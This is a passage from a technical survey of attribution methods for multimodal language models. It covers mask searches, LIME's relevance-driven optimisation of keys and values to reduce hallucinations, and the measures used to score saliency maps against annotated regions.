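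Both versions also start with one region visible. If that region is enough to determine the word, the curve is flat and the score is zero, as it would be for a word that doesn't depend on the image. Starting from the empty picture would fix this in the first formula.

### How large the gains are

Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE beat earlier methods by an average of 20.0% on insertion and 13.4% on deletion for captions, and by 20.6% and 8.1% for questions. The caption averages match the results for whole sentences, but the question averages match those for sensitive tokens only, which are tokens whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the image is hidden. Over whole answers, EAGLE's gains on the same three models are only about 5% on insertion and 3% on deletion.

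The comparison with iGOS++ also needs care. On LLaVA-1.5's sensitive tokens in MMVP, iGOS++ had an insertion score of 0.583 and a deletion score of 0.578. A random ranking would also give nearly equal scores, because removing a random half of the picture leaves the same kind of image as restoring a random half. Xing and colleagues' version scored much better with the same model and benchmark, at 0.811 for insertion and 0.366 for deletion. The numbers are not directly comparable, because they rescaled the scores and left out questions that did not depend on the image, but the difference is large. Chen and colleagues describe iGOS++ as sensitive to its parameters, and their settings may not have suited it. EAGLE's scores, 0.687 for insertion and 0.503 for deletion, do show a useful ranking. However, both methods optimise nearly the same quantities that these tests measure.

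A more practical use of the search is correcting hallucinations. When a model wrongly answered that an object was present or absent, Chen and colleagues ran the search for the correct answer to find which regions interfered with it. They then removed those regions until the model answered correctly. With at most 10% of the regions removed, EAGLE fixed about twice as many errors as the best alternative for each of three models. In one picture, LLaVA-1.5 had mistaken a surfboard for a snowboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork and detected it once the head of the fork was removed.

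### Where the search can go wrong

Neither search is certain to find the best mask. Gradient steps can stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the objective worse even though a very different mask would be better. Greedy search cannot undo an earlier choice. However, it is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value if adding a region never lowers the objective and the objective has diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less when more regions are already visible. Chen and colleagues designed $F$ with diminishing returns in mind but acknowledge that the property may not hold strictly.

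Gu and colleagues show that it cannot hold, except in the trivial case where each region contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. The formula for $F$ explains why. For any set of regions,

$$F(S) + F(V \setminus S) = 2n$$

A region therefore adds exactly as much to $F$ when it comes first as when it comes last. If its contribution can never grow as it moves later in the order, it can never shrink either. Greedy search may still work well, but it has no such guarantee here. In a test on pictures where an object detector had picked the wrong object, PhaseWin scored slightly higher on insertion than the full greedy search, 0.505 against 0.498, with about a third of the runs.

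The baseline image limits what a search can find. Blurring removes detail but keeps large areas of colour. If someone asks what colour the court is, the court is still green in the blurred copy, so the answer's score barely changes and there is no basis for extending the mask over the court. A black baseline would fix that, but it would cause the same problem for a question about whether a dog is black.

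The search also has little signal to guide it when the model would give the same answer to the blurred picture, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. The penalties then largely determine the mask. This is likely to happen with a hallucinated "yes" that comes from the wording of the question. Wrong answers are among those that users most want explained, but XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, the documentation of a software toolkit, warns that the method works poorly when a classifier is wrong or has very low confidence.

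Several masks can also work equally well. If the photograph shows two rackets, restoring either one is enough for a "yes", but deletion changes the answer only if the mask removes both. Whether the final mask covers the second racket depends partly on $\lambda_1$, which sets the penalty for removing more of the picture. Xing and colleagues' one-mask and two-mask versions differ by less than 0.02 on every score, but their maps may still highlight different places. Repeating the search from different starting masks and comparing the results would show how much the map depends on the search.

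Finally, a search may change the answer by producing images unlike the model's training data. Faint pixel patterns can change a neural network's output without hiding any object, and a mask with one value per pixel gives the search 112,896 numbers to adjust in a 336-by-336 image. Because $f$ is a logarithm, reducing a probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers $f$ as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.1, so the deletion term keeps rewarding such patterns even when the answer is already unlikely. Smooth or coarse masks make these patterns harder to form. The insertion term also discourages them, since a pattern that suppresses the answer will not usually produce it when shown alone.

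EAGLE's fixed regions rule out fine patterns, but a picture with most of its regions missing is still unnatural. Chen and colleagues describe a rise and fall in probability, which means that a model can be more confident with part of a photograph than with all of it. Xing and colleagues' average insertion score of 0.965 on CV-Bench may have a similar cause. An average so close to 1 means that either the answer recovered almost completely after the first few percent of pixels, or some partly blurred pictures scored higher than the originals. In the second case, the highlighted regions are sufficient in a blurred picture, but the model may have relied on other regions when it saw the whole photograph.

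## Shifting relevance by optimising the model's internal state

LIME (Learning Inference-time Modality Enhancement), which Allouche and Keshet designed to reduce hallucinations, changes the model's internal state as it answers so that the perceptual tokens receive more of the relevance. It leaves the picture unchanged, unlike the mask searches, which alter the picture but not the model. LIME produces an answer and a heatmap, and both can differ from what the unaltered model would have given.

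The approach can only help if the model already holds visual information that it does not use enough, and there is some evidence that it does. *InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) took the tokens that LLaVA-1.5 had computed for the region containing the evidence and appended a copy of them to the input. The copy contained no new detail, yet accuracy rose by 12.1%. Copying the same number of tokens from across the whole image raised it by 2.3%. However, this test relied on knowing the right region in advance, and LIME does not have that information.

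### What happens at each token

LIME adds small changes, written $\Delta$, to the key and value of every token, including text tokens, in every layer. The key affects how much attention a token attracts, and the value is the content it passes on. Within a layer, every attention head gets the same changes, which reduces the number of variables. For LLaVA-1.5 and an input of 600 tokens, that still leaves about five million numbers to adjust (32 layers, 600 tokens, and 128 numbers each for the key and the value).

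For the question about the tennis racket, the procedure is as follows:

1. LIME sets $\Delta$ to zero and runs the model. Suppose "yes" has the highest logit.
2. It computes every input token's relevance for that logit with AttnLRP.
3. It computes a loss that is low when the perceptual tokens have most of the relevance and the model's probabilities have hardly changed.
4. It adjusts $\Delta$ by one gradient step to lower the loss, and runs the model again with the new keys and values.
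5. After about seven steps, the altered model emits its token, which may now be "no". LIME discards $\Delta$ and starts again from zero for the next token.

Allouche and Keshet define relevance for the generated token, but the model has not yet generated that token during the search. The logit in step 2 is presumably that of whichever token has the highest logit at that point. LIME isn't given the correct answer, so it can raise the image's contribution to a wrong "yes" as easily as to a right one.

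Adjusting keys and values by gradient steps is an older idea. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) did this at every token, usually with 3 to 10 steps, to make the language model GPT-2 write about a chosen topic such as space or politics. Human judges found the text on topic 47% of the time, compared with 11% for the unchanged model. For multimodal models, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *ControlMLLM*, optimised a change to the visual tokens so that the words of the prompt attended to a region the user had chosen. *Test-Time Computing for Referring Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) speeds up this optimisation by concentrating on the attention maps for key words and middle layers. Unlike all of these, LIME optimises relevance, and it needs neither a topic nor a region.

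### The losses

LIME first converts the relevance scores into shares that add up to one. With $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of perceptual tokens and $\mathcal{T}$ for the text tokens, including those the model has already written, the share of token $i$ is:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(\Phi_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{P} \cup \mathcal{T}} \exp(\Phi_k/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, which exaggerates differences in relevance. If one token's relevance is 0.5 higher than another's, its share is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as large. These shares therefore differ from each token's percentage of the total relevance.

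If someone has marked the region $\mathcal{G}$ that contains the evidence, the loss can target it directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} \log s_i$$

Allouche and Keshet use this supervised loss only for comparison, since a user who already knew the region would hardly need the method. The normal, annotation-free loss covers all the perceptual tokens:

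$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} \log s_i$$

On its own, this loss could alter the model until it wrote nonsense. LIME therefore adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the altered model's next-token probabilities $p_\Delta$ and the original ones $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p_\Delta(v) \log \frac{p_\Delta(v)}{p(v)}$$

The search minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 for four of the five models that Allouche and Keshet tested, and 0.007 for the fifth, Qwen2-Audio.

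The penalty for changing an answer is much smaller when the original model is uncertain than when it is confident. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the altered model swaps them. The divergence is 0.08, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the swap adds 0.008 to the loss. If the original model had given "yes" a probability of 0.95, ending at the same 0.4 and 0.6 would add 0.114, about 14 times as much.

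### Why the search needs second derivatives

To improve $\Delta$, LIME has to know how each relevance score would change if a key or value changed slightly. The relevance scores themselves already depend on derivatives. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that AttnLRP is equivalent to a modified form of gradient times input, in which the software alters a few layers' gradients but not their outputs. With a single input $x$ and a logit $z(x)$, ordinary gradient times input gives a relevance of $\Phi = x\,z'(x)$. Its slope is

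$$\Phi'(x) = z'(x) + x\,z''(x)$$

and the last term is a second derivative. In a full model, the software has to run backpropagation through the relevance calculation, which was itself a backward pass.

The modified gradients treat some quantities, such as the divisor in a normalisation layer, as constants. If the software still treats them as constants when it differentiates the relevance, the gradient used in the search omits part of the effect of $\Delta$ and is only approximate.

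Second derivatives can also be zero. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) optimised pictures to change the heatmaps of an image classifier that used ReLU. This activation function is made of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The paper therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the optimisation. The language models in LLaVA-1.5 and the Qwen models already use smooth activation functions, so LIME can work on them without this change.

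InCue, the method that Wu, Yu and Latecki propose, avoids second derivatives. It optimises a change to the visual tokens so that attention moves towards a target map. The target is the current attention multiplied by a gradient that measures how sensitive the model's uncertainty is to each token. InCue treats the target as fixed during each step and recalculates it before the next, so it only has to differentiate the attention. LIME cannot use the same shortcut because its objective is to change relevance itself.

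### The loss alone spreads relevance evenly

Allouche and Keshet report that LIME concentrates relevance in the annotated region. It is not obvious why the annotation-free loss would do this, since it treats all the perceptual tokens alike and, as they show in an appendix, favours an even spread of relevance.

The push that the loss exerts on a token's relevance is the negative of its slope:

$$g_i = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}}{\partial \Phi_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}(u_i - s_i)$$

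Here $u_i$ is $1/|\mathcal{P}|$ for a perceptual token and 0 for a text token. The loss therefore pushes every text token's share down and every perceptual token's share towards $1/|\mathcal{P}|$, the share it would have if relevance were spread evenly over the image.

In this example, the input has three perceptual tokens, with shares of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and one text token with a share of 0.3. The first token shows the racket and the other two show the court. An even spread would give each perceptual token a third. The table lists the pushes without the common factor of $1/\tau$. Its last column is for a different loss, $-\log \sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} s_i$, which sums the perceptual shares before taking the logarithm.

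| Token | Share | Annotation-free loss | Supervised loss | Sum inside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 0.5 | −0.167 | +0.500 | +0.214 |
| Court | 0.1 | +0.233 | −0.100 | +0.043 |
| Court | 0.1 | +0.233 | −0.100 | +0.043 |
| Text | 0.3 | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.300 |

The annotation-free loss pushes the racket's relevance down, even though the racket is the strongest perceptual token and the correct one. The supervised loss pushes it up, as does the loss in the last column, which favours whichever perceptual token is already strongest. The preference for an even spread therefore comes from the position of the sum. Allouche and Keshet put the sum outside the logarithm because earlier work on contrastive learning, which trains networks to tell matching examples from others, had found that this made optimisation more stable.

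If the loss could set the relevance scores directly, it would spread them evenly over LLaVA-1.5's perceptual tokens, leaving only 3.5% of the relevance on the racket. (The loss could approach this state but never reach it, since a text token's share falls to zero only if its relevance goes to minus infinity.)

In a real input, much of the push may fall on a few text tokens. Suppose one text token has a relevance of 1 and everything else is close to 0, so that token's share is about 97%. The loss pushes it down by 0.97 and pushes each of the 576 patches up by less than 0.002. The loss therefore affects the text strongly but has very little influence over which patch gains. If a racket patch held the 97% share instead, the loss would push that patch down just as strongly.

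### How the frozen model filters the push

LIME can change relevance scores only indirectly, by changing $\Delta$, and the resulting scores depend on the model. Allouche and Keshet argue that because of this dependence, an even push produces a concentrated change.

The paper first claims that LIME mainly moves relevance between tokens, because total relevance is tied to the logit and the KL penalty keeps the output stable. This is only roughly true, since the penalty restricts probabilities, not logits, and AttnLRP loses some relevance in the softmax. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

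The next step approximates the KL penalty for small changes. The divergence is zero when $\Delta = 0$ and cannot be negative, so it has no slope there, and its leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each change in the keys and values alters the next-token probabilities. The more a change affects the answer, the larger its penalty.

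The relevance scores also respond to $\Delta$ almost linearly when it is small. Let $J$ be the matrix that contains the slope of every token's relevance with respect to every entry of $\Delta$. The change in relevance is then about $J\Delta$, and the search amounts to minimising

$$-g^\top J \Delta + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $\lambda F \Delta = J^\top g$. The solution, and the change in relevance that it causes, are

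$$\Delta^\star = \frac{1}{\lambda} F^+ J^\top g, \qquad \delta\Phi \approx J\Delta^\star = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, S g, \qquad S = J F^+ J^\top$$

where $F^+$ is an inverse of $F$ that leaves out any direction in which $F$ is zero. (The appendix prints $\frac{1}{2}$ in place of $\frac{1}{\lambda}$ in the first formula, but the second has it right.)

$S$ acts as a filter whose factors apply from right to left. $J^\top$ converts the push on the relevance scores into changes to the keys and values, $F^+$ reduces the changes that would disturb the answer most, and $J$ converts what remains back into relevance. Two tokens tend to gain or lose relevance together if the same changes affect both without disturbing the answer much.

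In the example with four tokens, suppose the only easy change moves relevance from the text to the racket. The loss pushes the racket down, but it pushes the text down harder, and this change cannot lower one without raising the other. The net push along that direction is $-0.167 + 0.3 = 0.133$, so the racket gains relevance, which shows how a loss that opposes concentration can still produce it.

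The filter can also send relevance to the wrong place. Suppose another change moves relevance from the text to the first court token. The net push along that change is $0.233 + 0.3 = 0.533$. If both changes are available and equally easy to make, the court gains four times as much as the racket. The racket gains more only if the model is over twice as sensitive in the racket's direction as in the court's, because the sensitivity enters $S$ twice.

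It might be, because if a change to the keys raises several tokens' contributions by the same percentage, a token that starts with five times as much relevance as another will gain five times as much. But this applies to any token with high relevance, so if the model relies on the court to answer "yes", relevance would concentrate on the court.

The filtering is therefore a mathematical result for small $\Delta$, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that the directions the model favours match the correct region. Allouche and Keshet infer this match because relevance gathered in that region in their measurements. Calculating $S$ for some images and checking which tokens it favours would test this more directly.

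The derivation also simplifies the search that LIME runs. The vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5 has 32,000 tokens, so $F$ can have at most 31,999 independent directions, while $\Delta$ has about five million entries. The approximate penalty is therefore zero in nearly all directions. If any of these directions also shifts relevance in a way that reduces the loss, the expression above has no minimum, because a larger $\Delta$ always lowers it further. $F^+$ avoids this problem by ignoring those directions, but LIME's gradient steps can follow them, so the steps could in principle move relevance in patterns that $S$ excludes, including the even spread.

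LIME may not get close to $\Delta^\star$ either. The KL penalty has no slope at zero, so the first step depends only on the relevance loss. The search uses Adam, which rescales each entry's step so that the first step is about the same size for every entry, however large the gradient. With the learning rate of 0.0003 used for LLaVA-1.5 and Adam's usual settings, no entry can move by more than about 0.002 in seven steps.

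Steering a frozen model evenly across an image does not always produce a useful change. When Wu, Yu and Latecki steered attention towards the sensitivity map alone, which was almost uniform, accuracy barely improved. In their example, the question was about one child in a picture, but attention spread evenly and missed the child. Multiplying the map by the model's current attention solved the problem, because the target then favoured regions that already received attention. The result shows that the outcome depends on more than the model being frozen, though their search adjusted visual tokens and attention, so it does not establish that LIME will fail in the same way.

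### Cost and settings

LIME is slow because every output token needs several runs of the model, each with a relevance calculation and a backward pass through that calculation. The table shows Allouche and Keshet's measurements on LLaVA-1.5 for LIME and two other methods that reduce hallucinations without training. OPERA discourages the model from relying too much on a few dominant tokens, and MemVR modifies the model's hidden representations. Accuracy is measured on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture.

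| Method | Tokens per second | Slowdown | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 3.02 | 1.0× | 26.2 GB | 83.5% |
| OPERA | 0.82 | 3.7× | 39.1 GB | 87.5% |
| MemVR | 2.90 | 1.04× | 26.5 GB | 88.5% |
| LIME, 5 steps | 0.45 | 6.7× | 34.8 GB | 88.8% |
| LIME, 7 steps | 0.32 | 9.4× | 34.8 GB | 90.3% |

At seven steps, a description of 100 tokens would take more than five minutes instead of about 33 seconds. Qwen2-Audio slows down by a similar factor, 9.2. At five steps, LIME is hardly more accurate than MemVR, which adds almost no computing time. LIME's advantage on this test comes mainly from the last two steps.

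Allouche and Keshet also compared changing early layers (0–8), middle layers (12–20), late layers (24–32) and the whole network, with three, five or seven steps. Changing every layer worked best each time, and even three steps clearly improved on the unaltered model. With LLaVA-1.5, the early layers were consistently the best of the three partial choices, perhaps because an early change affects everything computed after it. The choice mattered less with Qwen2-Audio.

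The KL weight works best at intermediate values. A small $\lambda$ allows larger changes, and a large one keeps the model so close to its original behaviour that LIME has little effect. The penalty has no influence on the first step, but a large $\lambda$ limits LIME within seven steps, so the penalty matters in practice. The best setting may differ between models and tasks, and Qwen2-Audio's weight is about a fourteenth of the others'. Allouche and Keshet ran this comparison on questions that also appear in their main results, so if they used it to choose the weights, the main results may slightly overstate LIME's performance.

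They also tested changes to the keys alone and to the values alone. Each version beat the unaltered model, and changing both worked best.

### Explaining a model and changing it

LIME's final map describes the altered computation rather than the original one. If LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answers "yes" and LIME changes the answer to "no", the map explains a "no" that the original model did not give. Explaining why the model hallucinated the racket requires the map for $\Delta = 0$, which LIME computes in its first step and can save without extra computation. In a longer answer, LIME uses a different $\Delta$ for each token, so a map summed over several words combines results from a different altered model for each token.

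The altered map is the right one for a user who receives the altered answer. But LIME optimises $\Delta$ for its effect on the relevance scores, so a rise in the perceptual tokens' share shows that the optimisation worked and is not independent evidence that the answer now depends more on the picture. Such evidence could come from blurring the racket while LIME is running and recording whether the answer changes.

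An optimiser can change a map drastically while the model's output stays almost the same. Dombrowski and colleagues showed this on image classifiers, using a loss much like LIME's, with one term that moved the heatmap towards a target and another that kept the output close to its original value. A barely visible change to a picture of a dog made its heatmap resemble that of a cat picture. They repeated this on 100 images for each of six mapping methods, including a version of LRP, and the predicted class never changed. They used a few thousand steps and set a specific target, whereas LIME takes seven steps and has no target region.

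Changing the values can also add content that was never in the picture. If LIME alters the value of a court patch so that the patch raises the logit for "yes", the map may credit the patch, although the added content came from $\Delta$. A strict application of LRP would give $\Delta$ its own share of the relevance, as it would for any other constant added to a layer. Changing only the keys avoids most of this problem, because within each layer it can alter how much attention a token receives but cannot add content to that token's value.

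Relevance can also guide an answer without changing the model's internal state. *Attribution-Guided Decoding* (Komorowski, Golimblevskaia et al., 2025) takes several tokens to which the model assigns high probability and chooses the one with the highest attribution to a user-specified part of the input. For the racket question, this would mean mapping "yes" and "no" separately and choosing the one with the higher attribution to the image. The choice may still be wrong, but both maps would describe the original model, and comparing them requires no second derivatives.

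## Scoring and displaying a map against the annotated region

LIME can move relevance from the words of the question to the image, but a user also needs to know whether the map highlights the racket. Looking at the heatmap may be enough for one photograph. To compare methods over hundreds of photographs, researchers mark the evidence in each one and calculate how well the map overlaps the marked region, which measures the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

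### Four measures and two maps

In a closer photograph, the racket's outline covers 58 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 perceptual tokens, or 10%. Two hypothetical maps of this picture show how much the common measures can conflict.

In the patchy map, 20 of the racket's tokens each hold 1.25% of the image's relevance, and its other 38 tokens together hold 2%. One token on the player's shoe holds 2%, and the remaining 517 tokens together hold 71%. In the nearly flat map, every racket token holds 0.182% and every other token about 0.173%.

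Relevance localisation is the relevance inside the annotated region $\mathcal{G}$ divided by the relevance of all the perceptual tokens $\mathcal{P}$:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} \Phi_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} \Phi_i}$$

The patchy map scores 27% and the nearly flat one 10.6%. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls the same quantity relevance mass accuracy. Its benchmark consists of questions about 10,000 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and the rendering program supplies the exact outline of every object.

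Large regions inflate this measure, since a map that is the same everywhere scores 90% if the region covers 90% of the picture. Squaring the scores would also raise the patchy map's localisation from 27% to 70%, without changing the order of the tokens. Arras and colleagues had to combine three colour values per pixel into one positive number, and of the ten ways they tried, sums of squares gave the best mass accuracy.

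Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order. If the region has $K$ tokens, it is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring tokens that lie inside:

$$R = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_K \cap \mathcal{G}|}{K}$$

In the patchy map, the shoe and the background outrank 38 of the racket's tokens, so the score is 20/58, or 34%. The nearly flat map scores 100%, even though its top tokens barely differ from the rest.

The pointing game checks only the highest-scoring point. A hit means that this point falls inside the region, and the accuracy over many pictures is

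$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The patchy map misses because of one token on the shoe, and the nearly flat map hits. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the game to test maps of image classifiers. It widened every region by 15 pixels to be fair to a method whose maps were only seven cells across. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a stricter version that counts every point above a threshold as a hit or a miss, but a map with one bright pixel in the right place still gets a perfect score.

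Intersection over union (IoU) also starts with a threshold $b$. If $H$ is the set of tokens that score above it, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap \mathcal{G}|}{|H \cup \mathcal{G}|}$$

With the threshold halfway between the lowest and highest scores, the patchy map highlights 20 racket tokens and the shoe, for an IoU of 20/59, or 34%. When the threshold is raised to 70% of the way up, only the shoe remains highlighted and the IoU is zero. Arras and colleagues also criticise IoU for rewarding maps that fill the whole outline.

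| Measure | Patchy map | Nearly flat map |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance localisation | 27% | 10.6% |
| Rank accuracy | 34% | 100% |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| IoU, halfway threshold | 34% | 100% |

The ranking of real methods can also depend on the measure. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tests its method with and without a contrastive step, which subtracts the map for "not this object". With the classifier GoogleNet, the step raised pointing accuracy from 79.3% to 85.1% on one set of photographs, but it raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0% on another set, where the task was to draw a box around the main object. Sharper maps probably locate an object more reliably but cover less of it. For the box test, the researchers also tuned each method's threshold on separate images, and the best values ranged from zero to five times the map's average.

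### Agreement with human attention

Some studies use a map of where people look instead of a box. The VQA-HAT dataset records which parts of a blurred picture people chose to sharpen to answer a question. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) compared these records with attribution maps for Qwen2.5-VL's answers, averaging at least three people's maps for each question.

One of the two measures is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the locations in the two maps. The other is normalised scanpath saliency (NSS). It takes the set $B$ of locations where human attention is in the top 5%, and averages the model map's standardised scores there:

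$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \frac{\Phi_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are those of the model's map, so an unrelated map scores about zero and the maximum is about 4.4. But dividing by $\sigma$ magnifies small differences, so the nearly flat map would score 3.0 if all the human hot spots were on the racket.

| Method | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
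| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |

Raw attention scores moderately well on NSS but has almost no rank correlation with the human maps. It tends to give high values to the regions people focus on, but it ranks the rest of the image quite differently than they do.

Xing and colleagues had found a rank correlation of −0.20 on the same dataset with their mask search, and concluded that multimodal models look at different regions from people. Shen attributes that result to the search, which favours small scattered areas. The two studies used different models and possibly different questions, so the change from −0.20 to 0.25 could have other causes. An experiment in *GLIMPSE* gives stronger evidence that the mapping method alone can produce a low correlation. When Shen removed the setting that gives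 later layers more weight, the correlation fell from 0.250 to −0.167 with the same model.

Disagreement between a map and the annotated region also doesn't mean that the model used bad evidence. In one example, people who were asked what type of tennis court a picture showed looked at the player, while the map highlighted the clay surface and the lines. The model answered correctly, and the surface is surely better evidence than the player.

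On average, though, human attention was a good guide to the regions the model relied on. Shen blurred image patches in order of importance, and the model's confidence fell slightly faster when the order came from human attention maps than when it came from GLIMPSE. Over the first 30% of patches, the deletion score was 0.589 for the human maps and 0.617 for GLIMPSE, where lower is better. The human maps had a larger lead on insertion, where higher is better, scoring 0.502 to GLIMPSE's 0.424.

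### Enrichment and chance

Enrichment corrects relevance localisation for the size of the region, by dividing the share of relevance by the share of area:

$$E = \frac{L}{|\mathcal{G}|/|\mathcal{P}|}$$

The patchy map puts 27% of its relevance on 10% of the image, so its enrichment is 2.7. If the racket filled 173 tokens, or 30% of the image, the same 27% would give an enrichment of 0.9, which is worse than spreading the relevance evenly. The small racket in the corner fills only 20 tokens, so 27% there would give an enrichment of 7.8.

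So a low share can be a good result. *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026) measured how much of a model's attention fell inside the box marking the evidence in document images. For the model's answer tokens, the share was only 0.142 to 0.167, but a uniform map would have scored 0.040.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) uses a measure similar to enrichment, the attention in the correct box divided by the average attention in boxes of the same size. The ratio was well above 1 in most layers of four models, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. *ConFoThinking* (2026) similarly found that when Qwen3-VL-8B gave the wrong coordinates for an object, its attention in some middle layers still favoured the correct region.

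Dividing by area and comparing with same-size boxes are not quite equivalent. A box of five by four tokens fits into LLaVA-1.5's grid in 420 positions. A central token falls inside the box in 20 of those positions and a corner token in only one, so averaging over the boxes gives the centre more weight than dividing by area does.

The maximum enrichment depends on the size of the region. At most 100% of a map's relevance can fall inside the region, so the maximum is 10 for a region covering 10% of the image and 3.3 for one covering 30%. Arras and colleagues scored their LRP maps against four sets of outlines for complex questions. The table adds the enrichment, estimated from the average sizes of the outlines.

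| Objects in the annotated region | Share of image | Relevance inside | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the question identifies individually | 5.1% | 82% | 16 |
| Those, plus the last group it selects | 6.4% | 84% | 13 |
| Every group it selects at any step | 12.0% | 91% | 7.6 |
| All objects in the scene | 16.2% | 96% | 5.9 |

Localisation rises down the table and enrichment falls, though the maps are nearly the same, so both numbers are hard to interpret without the size of the region. Average enrichment over many pictures also depends heavily on the smallest regions, since a single token with 5% of the relevance has an enrichment of 29. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) avoids this by comparing the attention per token inside and outside the object on a scale where a uniform map scores 0.5. If the score is the inside value divided by the sum of the two, the patchy map gets 0.77, and no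 region can score above 1.

A uniform map is also too easy to beat, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a blob at the centre of the image is a necessary control. In the original pointing game, always pointing at the centre was correct 69.5% of the time on the VOC07 photographs, while LRP on one of the classifiers scored 68.1%. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, the centre scored 27.7% and LRP 32.5%.

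Recent tests of multimodal models would also benefit from a centre baseline. When Chen and colleagues played the pointing game with words from LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO pictures, TAM scored 18.2% and LLaVA-CAM, a gradient method, scored 24.7%. Both scores are below the 27.7% for always pointing at the centre, but that figure comes from a different test, which chose and marked the objects differently. Only a centre baseline on the same pictures could show whether these methods did worse than pointing at the centre.

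Another control is the map for a different question about the same picture. If the map for "What colour is the sky?" places 25% of its relevance on the racket, then 27% for the racket question is weak evidence that the question directed relevance there. The racket may attract relevance whatever the user asks, as attention sinks do.

*HumaniBench* (2025) builds this control into the map. It divides each patch's attention by the attention the patch gets when the model is describing the image, then compares the correct box with all boxes of the same size. The division removes patches that are always bright, but it can exaggerate faint ones. If a patch's share of attention rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, its ratio is 5, although it received almost no attention in either case. The description may also mention the racket, in which case the division removes attention that belongs there.

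### Problems with the annotations

Boxes include background, such as the court visible in the corners of a box around a diagonally held racket. Chen and colleagues scored the pointing game with both boxes and exact outlines. On LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-CAM's score fell from 24.7% with boxes to 11.7% with outlines, so more than half of its hits within boxes had landed on background. The score for iGOS++ fell from 66.2% to 55.8%, and EAGLE's fell only from 80.5% to 77.9%.

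Fitting a box to the token grid can enlarge the box further. *LOCUS* (2026) counts a grid cell as part of the region if the box touches it at all. With LLaVA-1.5's 14-pixel patches, a 70-by-56-pixel box aligned with the grid covers 20 tokens. If the box shifts half a patch horizontally and vertically, it touches 30, and the chance level rises from 3.5% to 5.2%.

The evidence may also lie outside the object. Even in the CLEVR-XAI scenes, which have a plain grey background, a model could recognise a shape from its shadow, which the outlines leave out. In photographs, context is often informative. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) treats relevance outside the box as a finding about the classifier. It computes the ratio of relevance outside the box to relevance inside it for 20 kinds of object. For aeroplanes and sheep, most of the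 relevance is inside.

The same number is therefore used both to test the map and to measure the model. If only 27% of the relevance is on the racket, overlap alone cannot show whether the method misplaced the relevance or the model recognised a tennis match from the court.

A low score is most ambiguous when the model's answer is wrong. In one CLEVR-XAI scene, the model answered that a yellow rubber ball was brown. All 11 mapping methods put almost none of their relevance on the ball, and the maps suggest that the model used a small brown cylinder instead. A score of zero may be correct for a faithful map here, so Arras and colleagues evaluate the methods only on correct answers.

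Some questions need several regions. To answer "Are there two rackets?", a model has to find both, but a map that puts all its relevance on one of them still has a localisation of 100%. Scoring each racket separately would show that the map missed the other. A similar problem arises within a single box when all of it matters. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) notes that its questions about medical images were designed to require the whole box, but its measure counts only the total attention inside the box.

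When the object is absent from the image, no region is correct. For example, answering "no" to a question about a racket that isn't in the photograph might require evidence from the whole picture. Arras and colleagues drop such questions, and Allouche and Keshet measure localisation only where the object is present. This makes the scores well defined, but it excludes every case in which a model reports an object that isn't there.

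*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* also tests function words, which have no region to locate, by rewarding maps that leave the image unmarked. A method can score well on this test by marking almost nothing. Liang and colleagues report that Grad-Rollout, a gradient-based form of attention rollout, left 99.5% of the image unmarked for function words but had an IoU of only 1.3% for objects. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low, and Grad-Rollout gets 2.5%. An unmarked image would also be the wrong target when a model answers "no" after actually searching the image.

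### From scores to a picture

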